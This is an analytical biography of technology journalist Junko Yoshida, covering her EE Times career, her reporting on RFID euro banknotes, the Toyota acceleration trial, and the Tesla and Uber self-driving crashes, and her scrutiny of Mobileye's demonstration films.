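# Junko Yoshida's career in technology journalism, from EE Times to the Ojo-Yoshida Report

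## Her career at EE Times

Junko Yoshida is a technology journalist who spent about three decades at *EE Times*, a trade publication for electronics engineers and their managers, and edited it from 2007 to 2012. She started in Tokyo, became known for her reporting on consumer electronics, then covered the chip industry, and later turned to the safety of self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems. In 2021 she and a former colleague, Bolaji Ojo, founded the Ojo-Yoshida Report, an online publication about the consequences of technology. She now works independently.

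### Readers, advertisers and owners

*EE Times*, short for *Electronic Engineering Times*, belongs to the trade press, which serves people who work in a particular industry and often depends on that industry's advertising. Gerard and Lilo Leeds launched it in 1972, a year after they began publishing a paper for electronics purchasing managers from their home on Long Island. The company history *CMP Media Inc* describes it as a weekly of business and technology news and analysis, along with opinion from government and industry leaders. The Leeds' company, CMP, used controlled circulation, giving the paper free to engineers and managers whose jobs qualified them and selling advertisers access to those readers.

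For a long time this paid very well. CMP's titles carried more than 40,000 pages of advertising in 1997, the largest share of any American technology publisher, and the company had sales of $473.9 million. But the newsroom's budget rose and fell with the industry it covered. Computer advertising weakened in 1998, amid instability in Asian markets and falling PC prices, and CMP laid off 50 people. On the paper's standing with readers, The Breker Trekker's *Congratulations to Richard Goering for a Great Career* (2015), a post on the blog of a company that sells to chip designers, calls *EE Times* "for many years the newspaper of record for electronics."

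In 1999 Miller Freeman, a subsidiary of the British group that soon became United Business Media (UBM), bought CMP. Writers Write's *Miller Freeman Inc. Acquires CMP Media* covered the deal at the time. UBM kept *EE Times* for 17 years and repeatedly renamed the unit that published it, whose names included CMP Media, CMP Technology, TechInsights, EE Times Group and UBM Electronics. Most of the dated evidence for Yoshida's career comes from press releases issued under these names, which are reliable for titles and dates but much less so for why anything happened.

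### From JVC to EE Times

The fullest account of her early life is in EE Times Group's *Junko Yoshida, EE Times Editor in Chief, to Share Insights* (2010), a release about a conference talk. Yoshida spent part of high school in West Hartford, Connecticut, as an exchange student, and took a degree in social science at Hitotsubashi University in Tokyo. She then worked in Tokyo as a main contact for the foreign press at JVC (the Victor Company of Japan), a manufacturer of the sort she would later report on as a journalist.

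Biographies disagree about when Yoshida moved from the electronics industry into journalism. EE Times Group wrote in 2010 that she had held increasingly senior posts at the paper "over the past ten years" and had nearly 30 years' experience in journalism. InformationWeek, a sister title, says she has written for *EE Times* since 1990. In 2023 the Embedded Vision Summit, a computer-vision conference where she appeared, said she had spent 11 years at a Japanese consumer electronics company and then three decades at *EE Times*.

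The 1990 date fits the other evidence far better. In December 2001 her publisher called her a "veteran" editor, which would be odd for someone a year or so into the job. EE Times Group also credited her with breaking stories on the emergence of digital television and the DVD, both of which date from the 1990s. The ten years in the 2010 release may cover only her senior posts. The release's "nearly 30 years" of journalism would then have to include her time at JVC, since eleven years there before 1990 would take her back to about 1979. She would have been a reporter or editor for about twenty years by 2010.

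The order of her posts is also uncertain. EE Times Group listed assistant Tokyo bureau chief, then European bureau chief in Paris, then West Coast bureau chief. The Embedded Vision Summit put the West Coast before Europe and added a period as news editor. Two stories from the winter of 2001–02 carry a San Mateo, California, dateline, which places her on the West Coast then but doesn't show which bureau came first.

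### Patent pools and banknotes

Those two stories give a fair idea of her early beat. The first concerns MPEG, a family of standards for compressing video so that a film can fit on a disc or be sent over a wire. Many companies own patents on the methods in each standard. A patent pool gathers their patents under one agent, so a manufacturer can take a single licence instead of bargaining with every owner. Yoshida (2002), in *MPEG-4 licensors add a 'use fee'*, reported the terms one such agent, MPEG LA, had set for 18 patent owners. Makers of phones, set-top boxes and disc players would pay 25 cents for each encoder or decoder, up to $1 million a year per company. The older MPEG-2 standard cost them $2.50.

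The hardware had become cheaper, but anyone who sold video to viewers in the format would now owe a usage fee of $0.00033 a minute, or about 2 cents an hour. Yoshida saw that this would be a problem for broadcasters. A company that streams over the internet can count its streams, while a broadcaster has no good way of knowing how many people played a programme. MPEG LA's head of licensing told her the agency was still studying the point. The story is weaker on the opposition. Yoshida writes that service providers and Hollywood studios "were said to be unhappy", but she quotes none of them by name. Her list of patent owners includes JVC, her former employer. She doesn't mention the connection, though it was by then about twelve years old.

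The other story spread much more widely. Thirteen days before the euro went into circulation, Yoshida (2001) wrote in *Euro bank notes to embed RFID chips by 2005* that the European Central Bank was working with technology partners to put radio tags into the fibres of its banknotes. RFID, or radio-frequency identification, uses a tiny chip with an antenna. The cheap tags that might suit a banknote have no battery. They draw power from the signal of a nearby reader and send back stored data, such as a serial number. Such a tag would make notes harder to forge and let the police follow money through a ransom or a laundering scheme.

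She had confirmed less than the headline claimed. A spokesman for the bank acknowledged a project but would not discuss its technology. Two chipmakers, Philips and Infineon, said they knew of the project and were under strict nondisclosure agreements. Much of the rest of the article examines whether tagged banknotes could be made. Kevin Ashton, who ran a research centre on such tags at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told her that the tags cost between 20 cents and a dollar, too much for most notes, and that nobody had a high-volume process for joining so small a chip to its antenna. A Philips executive said the chip would have to be no more than about 50 microns thick to survive folding. Industry sources suggested that only the larger notes, of 200 and 500 euros, might justify the expense.

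The claim became more definite as others repeated it. On the day of publication, CMP Media stated in *EE Times Reports European Central Bank Plans to Embed Electronics* (2001) that the bank was "working with at least two major European semiconductor manufacturers", which was more than Philips and Infineon had admitted. *PC World* picked up the story the next day, as The E-Sylum's *Paper Euros May Contain Chips* (2001) records, and noted that it relied on unnamed inside sources. Two years later, the cryptographers Juels and Pappu (2003) wrote in *Squealing Euros* that the bank "has disclosed plans" for the tags. Their references include Yoshida's article.

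Juels and Pappu also considered who else could read the notes, which her story had not. EE Times Group later credited her with pioneering coverage of RFID and privacy, but this article mentions tracking only as a help to the police, and the critics she quotes worry about cost and durability. In one of Juels and Pappu's examples, a bar scans its customers' driving licences together with the serial numbers of the notes in their wallets, then sells the matched list to a shop, which can now recognise people who merely walk past. They proposed that shops and banks re-encrypt the numbers from time to time so that each note's signal kept changing.

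Yoshida's report gained some support in June 2003, when Hitachi told the Japanese press that it had begun talks with the central bank about banknote chips, according to EDRi's *Radio chips in euro banknotes* (2003). The tagged notes never appeared. She had good evidence of a project, but the headline overstated it as a schedule.

### Editor in chief

By the middle of the decade the print business was shrinking, and it had become easy to move between the newsroom and the sales side. CMP Media (2005) made its editor in chief, Brian Fuller, publisher, with responsibility for raising sales revenue. His successor as publisher, Ross Ayotte, came from the advertisers, which were companies that the paper's reporters wrote about. Ayotte was a marketing director at the chipmaker ON Semiconductor and had earlier run advertising and public relations for part of another chipmaker, Analog Devices (CMP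 Technology, 2006). He called himself a long-time customer of *EE Times*, and his new superior welcomed his experience "on the client side".

Yoshida became editor in chief six months after Ayotte took over. On 20 June 2007, CMP Technology (2007) announced her promotion from executive editor for news, which put her in charge of news and industry coverage worldwide. The company merged the editorial staffs of *EE Times* and its technical site, TechOnline. Yoshida handled the news, while Patrick Mannion, as editor in chief of TechOnline, handled the design and product material. In the same release, CMP named Bolaji Ojo, who would go into business with Yoshida fourteen years later, business editor of *EE Times*. He had been editor of a magazine on electronics supply and manufacturing.

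The larger change was that online news now came before the weekly press schedule. The editorial director, Richard Wallace, said news was now "first and foremost an online function", and the weekly editions would carry a selection suited to each region. CMP Technology presented the changes as growth, but it also set print circulation at 100,000 from July, with 30,000 digital copies. Eighteen months earlier, CMP Media (2005) had claimed 150,000 readers and nearly half a million web visitors. The figures indicate a decline, but they don't give its exact size because readers and copies are different measures.

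The parent company's accounts show the same shift. According to United Business Media (2008), print fell from 75 percent of CMP's revenue in 2004 to 38.3 percent in 2007, while events grew to 34.2 percent and online products to 20.2 percent. Part of the shift came from UBM's eighteen acquisitions, which cost more than $225 million. Still, Yoshida had taken over a newspaper whose owner increasingly made its money from conferences and marketing services.

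Her best-documented project as editor is a digital special issue, *The Day the Lights Went Out in Japan*, on the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 and the power loss that followed. It won a gold award for business-to-business digital editions, and UBM Electronics (2011) reported that it had raised more than $133,000 for the American Red Cross. Yoshida said the staff had tried to draw lessons from how the government, utilities and technology companies responded. The subject is closer to her later questions about cars than to video formats, because she also asked what happens when a complicated system fails and how the people in charge of it behave.

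Her editorship ended in May 2012. UBM Electronics (2012) put "brand directors" in charge of its titles, and the editors of *EE Times* now reported to one of them, Alexander Wolfe. So did Yoshida, in a new post as chief international correspondent. The company gave no reason for the change. It wanted her to expand *EE Times*' journalism and events abroad, with a strong emphasis on China, and to plan the content of its conferences. Officially, the job was partly business development, but she seems to have used it to report. InformationWeek's undated biography from after the change lists her subjects as including cars and China's chip manufacturers, both those that own factories (fabs) and the "fabless" firms that design chips for others to make. Her first major story on car safety, which came out of a trial, dates from these years. *EE Times* stopped printing in the United States with the issue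 of December 2012.

### Under a parts distributor

In June 2016 UBM sold *EE Times* and six sister titles for $23.5 million to an affiliate of Arrow Electronics, a distributor of electronic components. UBM (2016) said the portfolio had earned $19 million the year before, only $3 million of it from print. Arrow runs the titles through a subsidiary called AspenCore.

Arrow Electronics, which bought EE Times from UBM, is a distributor that sells the products of companies the newspaper covers. Arrow Electronics (2016) promised an "unbiased" combination of media, design help and online sales. Its chief digital officer was more open about the commercial purpose, saying in CRN's *Arrow To Buy UBM's Technical, Electronics Media Portfolio For $23.5M* that he expected the titles to be a significant source of "traction and leads". But Nelson (2016), in *UBM to sell EDN, EE Times to Arrow affiliate*,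 reported that one trade editor likened the sale to leaving an unwanted pet at an animal shelter. Anderson (2016), in *Electronics Trade Press, the Bell Tolls for Thee*, saw a valid concern when independent journalists come to work for a company with its own products to sell.

Tom Anderson, himself a marketing executive at the chip-verification firm Breker, conceded that advertisers had always put pressure on the press and that some supposedly independent sites already took payment for favourable treatment. He was writing within two weeks of the announcement, so his worry was about what Arrow might do. AspenCore's *Audience & Brands* professes a commitment to editorial independence, as one would expect of any publisher. The articles its reporters went on to publish are a better test of that independence, and Yoshida's coverage of cars from these years is a good part of the evidence.

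She was promoted again under the new owner. *AspenCore Guide to Sensors in Automotive*, a post by an official of SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, calls her AspenCore's global editor-in-chief. A 2024 speaker biography from Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, also mentions her time as "global EiC". Neither gives the date of her appointment, but the SEMI post appears to date from mid-2020, since it mentions the pandemic and counts two and a half years from a project begun in late 2017. Her biographies don't say when she left *EE Times* either, but it was presumably between mid-2020 and September 2021, when she and Ojo announced their own publication. By 2026 the Embedded Vision Summit was introducing her as an independent journalist with a newsletter, Junko's Tech Probe.

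Yoshida managed the guide that SEMI praised, a book, while she led the paper's coverage of automotive electronics. On an EE Times podcast, she said the first part contained new essays, the second contained articles from AspenCore's titles over the previous 18 months, and the third contained technical papers for reference. She had asked the essayists for their views without marketing "fluff". The head of Euro NCAP, the European programme that crash-tests new cars, wrote the foreword. The contributors included Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor and chief technology officer of the safety company Edge Case Research. Many of the others were consultants or helped write industry standards; they knew the subject first-hand, and some had clients in the field.

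### Driver assistance, automated driving and the two agencies

The book dealt with two technologies that are easy to confuse. Driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers or brakes while a human driver watches the road and stays responsible. An automated driving system does all the driving itself, at least in some places and conditions. A robotaxi is a ride-hailing car with such a system.

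Engineers often rate driving automation on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5, set by SAE International, a standards body. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. At Level 3 the system drives but can ask a person to take over. A Level 4 system doesn't need a person to take over as long as it stays within set limits, such as one city or good weather. Robotaxis without a driver are Level 4. A Level 5 system would drive anywhere and in any conditions that a human driver could manage. Nitin Dahad, writing in Yoshida's guide, thought Level 5 was unlikely before 2035.

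Two federal agencies deal with crashes involving either technology in the United States. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards, investigates suspected defects, and can order manufacturers to recall cars. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, including selected road crashes, to establish their probable cause. It then recommends ways to prevent similar accidents, often to NHTSA or the carmaker. The NTSB has no power to regulate, so either can decline to follow its recommendations.

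## Her reporting on a trial and on fatal crashes

### The Toyota verdict

A 2005 Toyota Camry crashed on a highway off-ramp in Oklahoma in September 2007, killing Barbara Schwarz and seriously injuring the driver, Jean Bookout. In October 2013 a county jury found Toyota liable and awarded $1.5 million each to Bookout and Schwarz's family. Toyota settled shortly afterwards, before a decision on punitive damages, which a court can add as punishment.

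The suit was one of several hundred over Toyotas that had allegedly accelerated on their own. Yoshida (2013) covered it in *Toyota Case: Single Bit Flip That Killed* because it was the first of these suits in which a jury heard extensive testimony from specialists in embedded systems, the small computers built into machines to control them. Some of these specialists had read Toyota's source code.

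Her main source was Michael Barr, co-founder of the consultancy Barr Group, who had testified for the plaintiffs and gave her an exclusive interview. Toyota considered the matter closed. NHTSA had ended its investigation in February 2011, after NASA engineers spent ten months examining the throttle electronics and found no electronic cause. Yoshida pointed out that NASA had not ruled out software. Barr told her that his group of seven experts had gone further than NASA had time to. They had looked inside the operating system, obtained the code of a second processor, and found mistakes in a Toyota analysis that NASA had relied on. Barr's report was more than 800 pages long, and the technical details had not been public until the trial.

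### From a flipped bit to an open throttle

The clearest account of the plaintiffs' theory comes from an engineer who went through Barr's testimony and slides and rejects the theory. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine published the engineer's critique in December 2016.

In a car with electronic throttle control, software determines how far to open the throttle, the valve that admits air to the engine. The Camry's main processor ran two dozen programs, called tasks. Yoshida compared them to phone apps that must all run all the time. The key task at the trial, known publicly only as Task X, ran many times a second. It checked how hard the driver was pressing the accelerator and stored a matching throttle angle in memory. Another part of the software then moved the throttle to the stored angle.

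The operating system kept one bit of memory, a 1 or 0, for each task. Task X ran while its bit was 1. If something changed the bit to 0, the operating system would stop running the task, and the stored angle would stay at the last value Task X had set. If the driver had been accelerating, the engine could then keep pulling after the driver lifted off the pedal.

Radiation can flip a bit in a memory chip, and so can a bug that makes a program write to the wrong place. Barr believed that Toyota's code had several such bugs. One concerned the stack, the memory where programs keep temporary data. If the stack grows past its limit, it overwrites whatever lies beyond. *Toyota's killer firmware*, an article in *EE Times*' sister title *EDN*, reported Barr's finding that Toyota had overlooked about 350 functions when it calculated the stack's maximum size. Toyota kept second copies of many important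 values so that the software could detect when one of them changed. According to Barr, it kept no second copy of the task bits or the stored throttle angle.

A second processor ran a fail-safe called the Brake Echo Check. If the driver pressed or released the brake after Task X had died, the check would detect the mismatch in about 200 milliseconds and return the throttle to idle. About three seconds later it would stall the engine. Barr objected that the check acted only when the brake pedal changed position, so it would not trigger if the driver's foot was already on the brake when the task died and stayed there. The 2005 Camry also had no brake override, a function that cuts the throttle whenever the driver brakes. *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)*, a post by a reader of the transcript to a mailing list on system safety, noted its absence. The brakes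 might also be too weak, because power brakes rely on engine vacuum, which an open throttle reduces.

Barr's team tested part of this in 2005 and 2008 Camrys. Barr told Yoshida that in those cars, the death of Task X alone could make the driver lose control of the throttle. No fail-safe detected more than half of the task deaths they studied. Barr also said the tasks could die in 16 million ways, far too many to test. That is about 2 to the 24th power, the number of combinations when each of 24 tasks can be running or dead.

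### What the trial had shown

The critic objected that these tests showed what would happen if the task died, while the case needed evidence that it had died in Bookout's car. By the critic's count, Barr's main theory required three hypothetical failures to occur together. The bit had to flip, and the stored throttle angle had to be large at that moment, which the facts of the accident made doubtful. Barr had given no reason why the third failure would ever happen.

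The critic also thought Barr's point about the brake pedal was irrelevant, because a driver who is already braking has normally let go of the accelerator. Task X would then have stored an idle setting before it stopped running, and the brakes would have stopped the car.

Barr had an alternative that avoided this problem, in which a second memory error overwrote the stored throttle angle with a large value. He compared memory errors to ricocheting bullets because one can do damage in several places, a comparison that also appears in Yoshida's article. But as the critic wrote in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, Barr identified no bug that had altered the throttle value and offered no evidence that the two pieces of data were close together in memory. The theory now required either two independent errors or a single error that happened to corrupt both pieces of data.

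The critic had not seen Toyota's code and disclosed that several carmakers had become clients after the review. Some of the plaintiffs' experts had not seen the code either. Philip Koopman said in slides on the case that he had testified for the plaintiffs without reading the source code (Koopman, 2014). He later wrote for Yoshida's guide to automotive sensors and worked with her again after she left *EE Times*.

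The argument from improbability is weaker than it looks, though. The crash had already happened, so the jury had to compare explanations that were all unlikely on any given trip, including a driver pressing the wrong pedal. A flipped bit leaves no trace once the engine computer restarts, and Barr maintained that the car's black box could wrongly record that the driver had not braked, so one would expect little physical evidence even if he was right. But the lack of evidence also means nobody could say how often such a failure occurs, which makes it hard to call it the likeliest cause. EE Times (2013) reported in a follow-up that readers argued over the same difficulty on its forum, where some asked how low a probability of failure is low enough.

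The headline claimed more than the trial had shown, because it presented one bit flip as the established cause of a death. Barr had testified only that the death of Task X, possibly along with other tasks, was more likely than not the cause. When Yoshida asked whether Task X could explain all the cases of unintended acceleration, Barr again spoke of a combination of task deaths. The jury held Toyota responsible, but its verdict didn't establish how the software failed or whether a bit flipped. A month later EE Journal (2013), another publication for engineers, described the evidence more accurately. It reported that there was "no smoking gun" and that the examination of the code showed that the car could have failed in this way, but not that it had.

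As with the euro banknotes, Yoshida had a real technical story, but the headline left out the doubt. Her opening is more careful. She asks whether bad code could kill a person and answers that "it could, and it apparently did," and she makes clear that the theory is the plaintiffs'. The larger fault is that nearly all the technical detail comes from the winning side's witness. Toyota's side appears only through the investigation that the company thought had cleared it, and no outside engineer assesses Barr's reasoning.

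The article is stronger on the regulator. Barr told Yoshida that the American authorities for aviation and medical devices had guidelines for safety-critical software, while NHTSA had none. That complaint doesn't depend on what happened to Bookout's Camry, and it came up again when cars began to steer themselves.

### Six questions about a Tesla

On 7 May 2016 in Florida, a Tesla Model S drove under the trailer of a truck turning across its path, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on. Tesla told the government on 16 May, but the public heard nothing until NHTSA announced an investigation on 30 June, 54 days after the crash. The announcement came just before the Fourth of July weekend, and IEEE Spectrum's *The Tesla Autopilot Crash Could Have Been Much Worse* called the timing "an old trick".

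Yoshida, then chief international correspondent, also began with the delay, and she asked why the agency as well as the company had waited. Her article of 7 July, EE Times' *Tesla's Fatal Crash* (2016), then went through six questions:

1. What did the front camera see just before the crash?
2. Why didn't the radar see the white truck?
3. Which hardware handled sensor fusion, the merging of camera and radar data into one picture?
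4. Who writes the perception software that interprets the data?
5. What about the algorithms for motion planning, which decide how the car should move?
6. How should the industry deal with corner cases, the rare situations that developers fail to foresee or test?

This time she had several sources, and they disagreed about why the car hadn't braked. Tesla said the car braked automatically only when the camera and radar both detected an obstacle. It said the camera had faced a white trailer against a bright sky, and the trailer's radar signal had resembled that of an overhead road sign, which the software ignores to avoid braking unnecessarily. Mike Demler, an analyst at the Linley Group, thought that if this was true, Tesla had "serious problems". Overhead signs hang at least 17 feet above the road, while the Model S is less than 5 feet tall and had hit the underside of the trailer. Phil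 Magney of Vision Systems Intelligence, a consultancy, guessed that the camera had detected the truck but the vision chip had no category for it.

Mobileye, which made that chip and whose test films Yoshida would later examine, said that automatic emergency braking of that generation was designed to prevent rear-end collisions, not to react to a vehicle crossing from the side. Tesla insisted that its own system would brake for any obstruction in the car's path. Yoshida reported both statements and noted that they conflicted.

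The NTSB answered the most important part of this in September 2017. It found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path, and that the system had neither braked nor warned the driver. Mobileye had told reporters something similar. The finding largely answers her first two questions, because it explains why the car didn't brake without dividing the blame between camera and radar. It also partly answers the sixth, because the system's designers had left out an ordinary event, a truck turning across a road. The third, fourth and fifth questions, about chips, programmers and planning software, had little bearing on the board's conclusions.

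None of the six questions was about the driver. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's inattention due to relying too much on Autopilot. It added that Autopilot's design had let the driver stop paying attention for long periods. Yoshida's article included part of this near the end, where Demler accuses Tesla of being too cavalier about using its customers as test drivers. In the comments under the article, she more bluntly blamed Tesla enthusiasts who filmed themselves driving with no hands, and Elon Musk for sharing one such video with his followers. Yet the article's opening sentence called Autopilot a "self-driving system", which is the same confusion she was complaining about.

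She was also inconsistent about blame. Early on she wrote that it was too early to point to any particular technical failure, but under the sixth question she wrote that the crash had exposed Tesla's failure to prepare for the unexpected. The NTSB's findings later partly supported her, though she could not have known that when she wrote, two months after the crash. She mainly proposed that the industry agree on a common way to model, simulate and test these systems. She cited Mary Cummings, a robotics professor at Duke University, who had told the Senate that March that developers' testing programmes were "woefully deficient", at least in what they disclosed.

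### The Uber test car in Tempe

Simulation became Yoshida's main subject after the next death. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with an experimental automated driving system and an operator behind the wheel who was supposed to take over if the system failed.

Yoshida responded with "Robocar Testing: It's Simulation, Stupid!" In simulation, developers run the driving software through computer-generated traffic, where a mistake hurts nobody and they can repeat a rare event thousands of times. She returned to the subject in April with "Uber's First Tragedy Likely Not the Last". She wrote that technology companies "(and the media)" had been so busy promoting driverless cars that they had given "short shrift" to the technology's many unknowns. She took up a question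 from Rick Calle of the chipmaker Qualcomm. He presumed that Uber used simulation but wondered whether anyone simulated failing sensors, sparse laser data at long range, or unpredictable events.

On 29 March, the University at Buffalo's *Uber crash shows need for more simulated testing of autonomous cars* (2018) presented arguments similar to Yoshida's from the computer scientist Chunming Qiao. In June, Engadget (2018) relayed a report by The Information that Uber had neglected its simulation software, much of which was incompatible with the code in the cars. The report seemed to support Yoshida's argument, but its sources saw no direct link between the neglect and Herzberg's death. Raj Rajkumar, a Carnegie Mellon engineer, said in Scientific American's *Uber Self-Driving Car Fatality Reveals the Technology’s Blind Spots* that simulation could never fully reproduce unpredictable situations,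 and that the technology would truly improve only through testing on roads.

In the first days many engineers suspected the sensors. *EE Times*' "Robo-Uber: What Went Wrong", which may not be Yoshida's work, described experts' shock that none of the sensors seemed to have detected Herzberg. The blog page *Uber self-driving test car involved in accident resulting in pedestrian death* (2018) preserves some of the article's reasoning. Demler calculated that at 38 miles an hour, about 17 metres a second, even a short-range radar should have given the car four to five seconds to respond.

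The sensors had worked, first detecting Herzberg about six seconds before impact, according to Fortune's (2018) account of the NTSB's preliminary report in May. The system classified Herzberg as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle, and 1.3 seconds before impact it determined that emergency braking was needed. But Uber had disabled emergency braking whenever the computer was driving, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior." Uber relied on the operator to step in, but the system had no way to alert her.

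The full investigation explained why the system reacted so late. According to the final timings in BTW Media, it first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away, but determined that she was in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact. In between, the software repeatedly changed its classification of her. It used an object's recorded positions to predict its path, but discarded them each time the classification changed, so it kept losing the evidence that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had not allowed for people who cross away from a crosswalk. Even at 1.2 seconds, the system waited another second before responding. Uber had added this delay to reduce false alarms, according to Visual Expert, a site on human factors in accidents.

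A good simulation could have exposed some of this. If Uber's developers had simulated a person with a bicycle crossing a road, with realistic sensor data, they might well have seen the labels changing and the predicted path disappearing. But a team that leaves jaywalkers out of its design can easily leave them out of its simulator too. Calle's list of exotic failures was sensible, but Uber had missed something much more ordinary. Everyone knows that people cross roads away from crosswalks, which makes Yoshida's talk of "unknowns" harder to apply here.

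Simulation would not have dealt with the operator either. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked away from the road for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), also examined the safety culture at Uber, which had assessed its risks poorly, supervised its operators badly and done too little to counter their complacency when the machine usually drove well. Uber had also switched from two operators per car to one.

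Koopman (2018) had foreseen the importance of this within weeks of the crash, in an *EE Times* essay titled *A Way Forward for Safe Self-Driving Car Road Testing*. Koopman argued that the car was a test vehicle, so people should expect its software to fail, and what mattered was why the operator had not prevented the harm. A company should therefore have to show that its operators stay attentive, have time to react, and can count on the car to obey them. This was a better diagnosis of the crash than Yoshida's, because it would have applied regardless of how good Uber's software was.

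The operator's lapse doesn't excuse the software, however. Visual Expert criticised the NTSB for leaving the driving system out of its list of causes. The board's choice is defensible, since every experimental car has faults that could kill someone if its operator isn't watching. But Uber's decisions to switch off the braking and give its operator no warning made her lapse much more dangerous. An article in The Conversation observed that only the trouble with classification involved cutting-edge artificial intelligence. The other problems came from fairly conventional engineering decisions, which Uber could have reviewed without a simulator.

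Yoshida's call for common testing standards holds up better than her emphasis on simulation. Developers' safety self-assessments were voluntary, and the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require them and evaluate them before any testing on public roads. According to FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*, federal guidance issued after the NTSB's report did not tighten the standards. Ensar Becic of the NTSB said that some published assessments were detailed and technical, while others were "marketing brochures".

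## Her examination of what driverless-car companies claim

Much of Yoshida's work on cars examined companies' promises before any accident had tested them. In May 2018, two months after the Uber crash in Tempe, Mobileye, an Israeli supplier that Intel had bought the year before, showed reporters its self-driving cars in Jerusalem. In *Can Mobileye Validate 'True Redundancy'?*, Yoshida (2018) told AI developers and the "tech-gullible media" to stop marvelling at fast processors. She asked whether the sensors gave the car accurate information, whether anyone could explain the AI's decisions and, above all, how a company could show that the car was safe. The event gave her some reason to ask, because a local television crew filmed one of the cars running a red light.

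### Five open issues in 2017

She had drawn up a longer list a year earlier in her EE Times article *5 Unresolved Issues Facing Robo-cars*. Companies were then promising their first Level 4 or Level 5 cars for 2019 to 2021, and Elon Musk had already called autonomous driving "a solved problem". The article draws on a lecture by Mobileye's co-founder Amnon Shashua and on interviews with analysts and the head of a start-up. Shashua said that people who thought such cars were just around the corner "don't know what they are talking about".

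The first topic was driving behaviour, by which Mike Demler, the analyst who had commented on the Tesla crash, meant the many things careful drivers do that no manual describes, such as slowing down to let someone into the lane or coping with a tailgater. By 2026 at least one company's cars could handle a good deal of this. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, carries the public without a driver in several American cities. *Rise of the machines*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), reports that between 2021 and 2024 Waymo's driverless cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often per mile than human drivers did. That figure is based on only two crashes, but the low end of its margin of error is still a 63 percent reduction. Crash counts also can't show whether a car merges gracefully or holds up the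 traffic behind it.

The next problem was how a car could learn such behaviour. Shashua preferred learning from data because it is easier to collect examples of two streams of traffic merging than to write rules for merging. The article concentrates on reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a score for the situation each one leads to, and gradually learns to choose actions that score well. But the software needs experience of rare events such as accidents, and nobody can safely stage enough of them. Drivers also negotiate differently from city to city, so each new place needs new data. Shashua called the difficulty of guaranteeing that learned software is safe "the Achilles heel of the entire industry". Engineers are still working on this problem. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) traces safety problems to the probabilistic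 behaviour of such software.

Testing was the third issue. Forrest Iandola, who ran the start-up DeepScale, told *EE Times* that the car industry's main standard for electronics suited engine controllers but not sensors that must interpret an unpredictable world. He also doubted that test miles proved much, since no fleet could encounter every combination of weather, terrain and erratic driving. He suggested that each part of the software should continuously report a confidence level, so that engineers could find the hardest cases without waiting for a crash. Companies can now seek outside approval. In May 2026, according to Mobileye's *AV Safety*, the German inspection company TÜV SÜD certified Mobileye's safety approach for Level 4. The certificate concerns how the company manages safety and is not a record of safe driving.

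The security worry was that a robotaxi has no driver to notice that something is wrong. A passenger might plug a device into the diagnostic port and give an accomplice access to the car's systems over the internet. Demler passed on a cruder idea, that a carjacker could stop the car by holding up a stop sign. The 2026 crash statistics don't settle this issue, because they can't show how a car would respond to an attack that nobody has tried.

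Yoshida's last question was "how good is good enough?" At the time, 35,000 people died on American roads each year, and Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, doubted that people would accept machines that killed even half that many. Shashua thought they would accept a few hundred deaths, as they accept occasional deaths from air bags. Ian Riches of the consultancy Strategy Analytics said the industry had no standard for an acceptable failure rate. A bill in Congress, the BUILD America 250 Act, would set one for driverless trucks that cross state lines. Their makers would have to show that the trucks are at least as safe as trucks without the technology, according to UL Standards & Engagement, a standards body.

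The list is still useful, partly because Yoshida asked about kinds of evidence and made no forecast of her own. Its main weakness is that it relies heavily on Shashua, whose company was developing products for the problems he described.

### Watching Mobileye's films frame by frame

Demler had complained in the 2017 article that every demonstration video showed a single car in free-flowing traffic. SlashGear's *Watch the video Mobileye says casts doubt on every other autonomous car* says one of the easiest ways to drum up hype is to put a camera in a prototype and send it around a city. Editing makes such videos even weaker evidence, because a cut can remove the moment when the safety driver grabbed the wheel, and faster playback can hide a hesitation or a late brake.

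In 2020 Mobileye released two films without cuts. The first, shown at the Las Vegas electronics show (Intel, *2020 CES*, 2020), followed a car using only cameras as it drove through Jerusalem among pedestrians and delivery vehicles and across unguarded intersections. The second lasted more than 40 minutes and split the screen between a drone's view, a view from inside the car, and a 3D model of the surroundings that the software had built from 12 cameras.

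Yoshida and *EE Times* could therefore compare the street with the car's model of it, and that autumn they did so frame by frame to see whether the software detected what a person would. The fullest account of the results comes from Mobileye itself, which emphasizes the praise. The films impressed *EE Times* overall, but Yoshida listed several "red flags". The software sometimes seemed unable to tell a truck from a bus, and objects flickered or vanished from the model while they were still in the street.

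She took these red flags to outside experts and to Mobileye's chief technology officer, Shai Shalev-Shwartz. By Mobileye's account, the experts didn't see them as potential problems. Shalev-Shwartz said the car's sensors could still detect an object that had disappeared from the display, and that the algorithms took into account that things don't just cease to exist.

That is a reasonable answer, but the film can't confirm it, because viewers saw only the display. Mistaking a truck for a bus may do no harm if the car keeps tracking the same large object, but it may be dangerous if the car starts tracking it anew. The Uber car in Tempe lost track of a pedestrian's path each time its software reclassified her. An engineer would need the internal data from the car in the film to find out whether it kept tracking the truck.

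Even an honest film of a 40-minute ride at 15 miles an hour covers only 10 miles of driving. Based on figures from Teoh and colleagues, human drivers in four American cities have a police-reported crash about once every 250,000 miles, or once in roughly 25,000 such rides. Mobileye also chose which ride to publish. The films could reveal common faults in perception, which is what Yoshida looked for, but they couldn't show that the car was safer than a human driver.

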